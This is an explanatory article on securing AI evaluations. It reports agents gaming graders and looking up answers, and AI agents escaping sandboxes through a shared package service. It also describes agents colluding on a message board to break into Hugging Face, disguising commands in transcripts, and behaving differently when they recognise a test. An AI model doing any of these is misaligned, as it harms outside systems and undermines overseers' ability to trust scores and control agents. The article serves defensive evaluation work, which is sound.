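A program has definite effects when it runs. If a hostile name makes our function return every client's contracts, the flaw is real, and we can establish that without interpreting any text. Refusals are harder to grade because reviewers often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Honesty is harder still, since a lie and an honest mistake can produce the same sentence. A model trained on judgments of harm or honesty may learn to give answers that persuade the judge, whether or not they are harmless or honest.

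This advantage depends on running the code. In Le and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict 88% of the time when it read a record of what the program had done, but only 61% when it read the source code. A judge that only reads code has much the same difficulty as one that reads a chatbot's answers.

Many security flaws in code also have a known repair that works in other programs. For example, a model that learns to send a client's name separately from the database query can do the same with a date or a password. Developers have no comparable repair for prompt injection. In code, Lunghi and colleagues found that feedback helped most when the repair was local, such as replacing a file-reading component with a safer one. The two weaker models they tested often broke the program when a repair required restructuring it.

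Our corrected function blocks SQL injection, but it still returns any client's contracts to any employee who asks. If employees should see only their own clients' contracts, the function needs an authorisation check, and none of these tools would report that it's missing. An analyser can't infer the rule from the code. An exploit test could log in as one employee and request the contracts of another employee's clients, but somebody would first have to specify who may see what. The reward would then be only as accurate as that specification, and a rule for one company's contracts might not apply to another program.

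Design flaws are even harder to correct this way. Every function in the email assistant could pass its tests while the product still lets a model send contracts without approval just after reading a stranger's email. Rewarding the code-writing model for each function won't fix this, because the flaw is in how the developers chose to combine the functions.

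## Testing the evaluation system itself

A model trained on a security tool's results can learn to pass the tool's checks without writing secure code. An agent that can run programs may also interfere with the test itself. The harness, the scorer, the file of correct answers and the sandbox (the isolated computer on which the agent works) are all software, and they have flaws. A team that relies on test results should therefore look for ways to attack its own evaluation system.

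### A threat model for the email test

Security engineers usually start with a threat model, which lists what is worth protecting, who or what could reach it, and what would go wrong if they did. Suppose the email assistant's developers give it a tool that runs short programs so it can analyse spreadsheets. They test it for leaks as before, by searching outgoing mail for the code from a marked contract.

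| What to protect | Who or what can reach it | How it could give a false score | How it could harm outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of planted emails and marked contracts | The assistant, if the list is on its machine | The assistant takes care only with the marked contract | It couldn't directly |
| The scorer and the log of outgoing mail | The assistant's programs, or a developer who changes the log's format | A leak counts as a clean run | It couldn't directly |
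| The test mail server | The assistant | If the server is down, every run looks clean | Real people receive the assistant's messages |
| Passwords and access tokens | The assistant, other agents, and anyone who reads the logs | The assistant can change its own records | Somebody gets into real accounts |
| Shared services, such as one that supplies software packages | Every agent under test | One run passes information to another | Agents reach the internet and attack other systems |

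All of these failures can happen by accident. The assistant might read the list while looking for a spreadsheet, or a developer might break the search of outgoing mail without noticing. If the team uses a language model to write the attacks, that model needs the same restrictions as the assistant.

### How often agents cheat

CAISI, the centre within NIST that tested ChatGPT Agent, searched its old test records for cheating and published the results in December 2025. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, so an agent can cheat without breaking any rule in its instructions. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which the agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, from grader gaming, in which the agent exploits the scorer to pass without doing the task.

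| Benchmark and task | How agents cheated | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: solve puzzles from hacking competitions | Looked up published solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix real bugs in open-source software | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version): exploit a known flaw in a server | Crashed the server another way | 4.8% |

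These are minimum figures, because CAISI's search may have missed some cases. They are also averages across models, which can hide large differences. For example, all five runs that CAISI found in the third row were by OpenAI's o4-mini, so its rate was about 1% and the other four models' rates were zero. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat on some of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1%.

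AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. An earlier study described in CAISI's *Background* found that more capable models generally cheated more. That study used benchmarks altered to be impossible to pass without cheating, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Cheating can make a result almost meaningless. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

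| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each row depends on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

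### When the test itself is wrong

The scorer can also be wrong even when no agent interferes with it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs for models to fix, and a fix is accepted if it passes a set of tests that were withheld from the model. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three engineers screened each task. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best published score at 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the slowdown.

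OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation, such as a function name the task never mentions | 35.5% |
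| The tests check for features the task never requested | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%, so the leading models had little room left to improve legitimately.

Some models' training data also contained the answers. The bugs come from public projects whose code AI developers use to train models. OpenAI tested three models, and all of them could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model reproduced from memory a required setting that was in the project's release notes but not in the task. A higher score could therefore reflect more memorization as well as better programming.

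OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed. This was a sensible way to find tests that reject good repairs, but it couldn't show how many tests accept bad ones, because a model would usually pass tasks with such tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later in 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

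### The attack on Hugging Face

Broken tasks also contributed to the most serious known failure of an AI evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure the full abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

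According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet. They also used it as a message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

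No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the ExploitGym tasks, and METR says some were impossible by mistake. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. In a similar but smaller case, AISI accidentally made a task impossible, which led a model to run code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test equipment. Impossible tasks lower a model's score and also give a persistent agent a reason to look for a way around the test.

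The attack didn't improve the agents' scores, because they had worked out early on how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check how they had obtained each flag, but the benchmark's public documentation led them to expect that it would, so they kept looking for a way to deceive the scorer.

OpenAI and METR emphasise different motives for the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions as a main cause, though it also says that agents' reasoning about the scorer prolonged the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. If METR is right, protecting the answers better might not have prevented the attack. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so their account of motives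 is provisional.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the signals OpenAI missed. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service in the same way, and they decided the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity caused the service to fail on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI didn't connect its tests with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

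OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running on these tests. OpenAI has since improved it using the investigation's findings, so the claim doesn't show how well it would have detected something unfamiliar.

### Six defences, in order

**Isolating the scorer.** The agent should not be able to change the scorer or the evidence the scorer uses. SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before grading, and CAISI found that all five models it examined had edited those files on at least one task, without success. For the email assistant, the team should take the outgoing messages from the mail server's log, on a machine the assistant can't reach.

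Transcripts need the same protection. METR found that agents had disguised some of the commands they ran in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but a second log outside the agent's control would show whether an agent had affected them.

Isolation doesn't fix a scorer that measures the wrong thing. Some CVE-Bench scorers checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so crashing it by any method earned a pass.

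**The answers should be out of the agent's reach.** CAISI found that one of its Cybench tasks included the solution in a configuration file that agents could read. The assistant has to be able to open the marked contract, since the test measures whether it leaks the contents, but the list showing which contract is marked should be stored where the assistant can't read it. The team should also generate a new code for each run so that the assistant can't learn it from another run. Public benchmarks are harder to protect. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, models' performance fell by about 15%. A sandbox can't remove answers that a model learned in training, so some tasks need to stay private.

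**Network restrictions and logging.** CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the centre now runs coding tests offline, but allows hacking tests to install packages and visit approved sites. Allowing package installation looks riskier since July, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service. It is safer to install the packages beforehand, or to give each run its own copy of the service with no internet connection.

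The email assistant's test server should accept messages to any address and deliver none of them. If it rejected outside addresses, the test couldn't detect a leak. Somebody also needs the authority to act on the logs. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

*How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* summarises a project in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley got near-perfect scores on eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving a single task. Any team can try this on its own test by replacing the agent with a few short scripts and checking that each gets the result it should.

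| Script used in place of the assistant | Leak check should report | Usefulness check should report |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | No leak | Fail |
| Replies "Done" to every request | No leak | Fail |
| Sends the contract to a stranger, then says it refused | Leak | Fail |
| Completes the user's task and ignores the planted email | No leak | Pass |

If the second script passes the usefulness check, the scorer is reading the assistant's claims instead of checking its work. The third script would reveal a broken mail log, which would otherwise make the assistant look perfectly safe. If nobody can write a version of the fourth script that passes, the task may be impossible. These scripts cost almost nothing to run because they don't call a model, but they detect only the failures the team thought of, and a capable agent may find others.

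Cheating is often too rare to find by reading a few transcripts. If it occurs in 0.3% of runs, a random sample of 100 has a 26% chance of including a case. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the centre uses several language models as reviewers. Each receives the transcript, the score, the intended solution, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. The reviewers rate their confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10 and cite the relevant messages. CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people check every case of successful cheating.

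CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, then refined their instructions, because a false alarm is easier to correct than a missed case. Telling the reviewers the intended solution and giving the agents clearer rules both made the reviewers considerably more reliable. They still make mistakes, as any judge does, so the team also has to estimate how many cases they miss. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* introduces a guide to the method that CAISI and AISI later helped write.

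In a test of ability, reviewers can start with the successful runs, since only those can inflate the score. The leak test is harder to review because a missed leak would be among the runs marked clean, which are usually the great majority.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough. In AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either, so reviewers also need to examine the models' actions.

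**The test system needs retesting after every change.** OpenAI closed the known routes out of the sandbox on 5 and 6 July, but agents found another within two days. As with planted emails, the team has to replay old escapes and also search for new ones, for example by instructing an agent to attack a copy of the test system that contains nothing valuable. OpenAI says it is building automated tests of this kind.

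A new model counts as a change even if the sandbox stays the same, because a more capable model may escape where the old one failed. A longer time limit also counts, since agents that did more reasoning in OpenAI's tests were more likely to join the message board. When a team finds a new loophole, it should also search old transcripts for it and correct any affected scores.

### Models that recognise a test

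Even a secure test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. Malware analysts have a similar problem. Some malicious programs check for signs of a sandbox, such as virtual hardware or a lack of personal files, and stay inactive if they find them. Analysts respond by making the sandbox look more like an ordinary computer.

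The email assistant's test mailbox might be just as easy to recognise. It could contain a dozen messages, all from invented companies and all dated that morning, and a contract containing a meaningless 20-character code. Filling the mailbox with years of realistic correspondence would help for the same reason it helps with malware.

The comparison with malware also fails in other ways. A programmer wrote the malware's check to hide what the malware does, and an analyst can find the check in the code and disable it. A model has no such line of code, and may have learned to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. A model that recognises a test may also behave worse, whereas malware hides by behaving better in the sandbox. OpenAI's agents reasoned about the scorer that would grade them, and that reasoning helped drive the attack on Hugging Face.

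Test conditions can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and standing instructions from its products. Results obtained without these may be good evidence of what a model can do but poor evidence of how often the finished product will do it.

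The team could look for evaluation awareness by planting the same emails in an obviously artificial mailbox and a realistic one, then comparing the leak rates. This takes as many runs as comparing two versions of the assistant. A difference would show that the setting affects the leak rate, but not necessarily that the model recognised a test. If the rates were the same, the model might still have recognised both mailboxes as tests.

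The model's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. It was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour. METR warns that if later models show far fewer signs of misconduct, they may have learned to avoid detection. The email assistant's developers should therefore keep checking its tool calls after release, when the mailboxes are real, and investigate if it leaks more often than it did in the tests.
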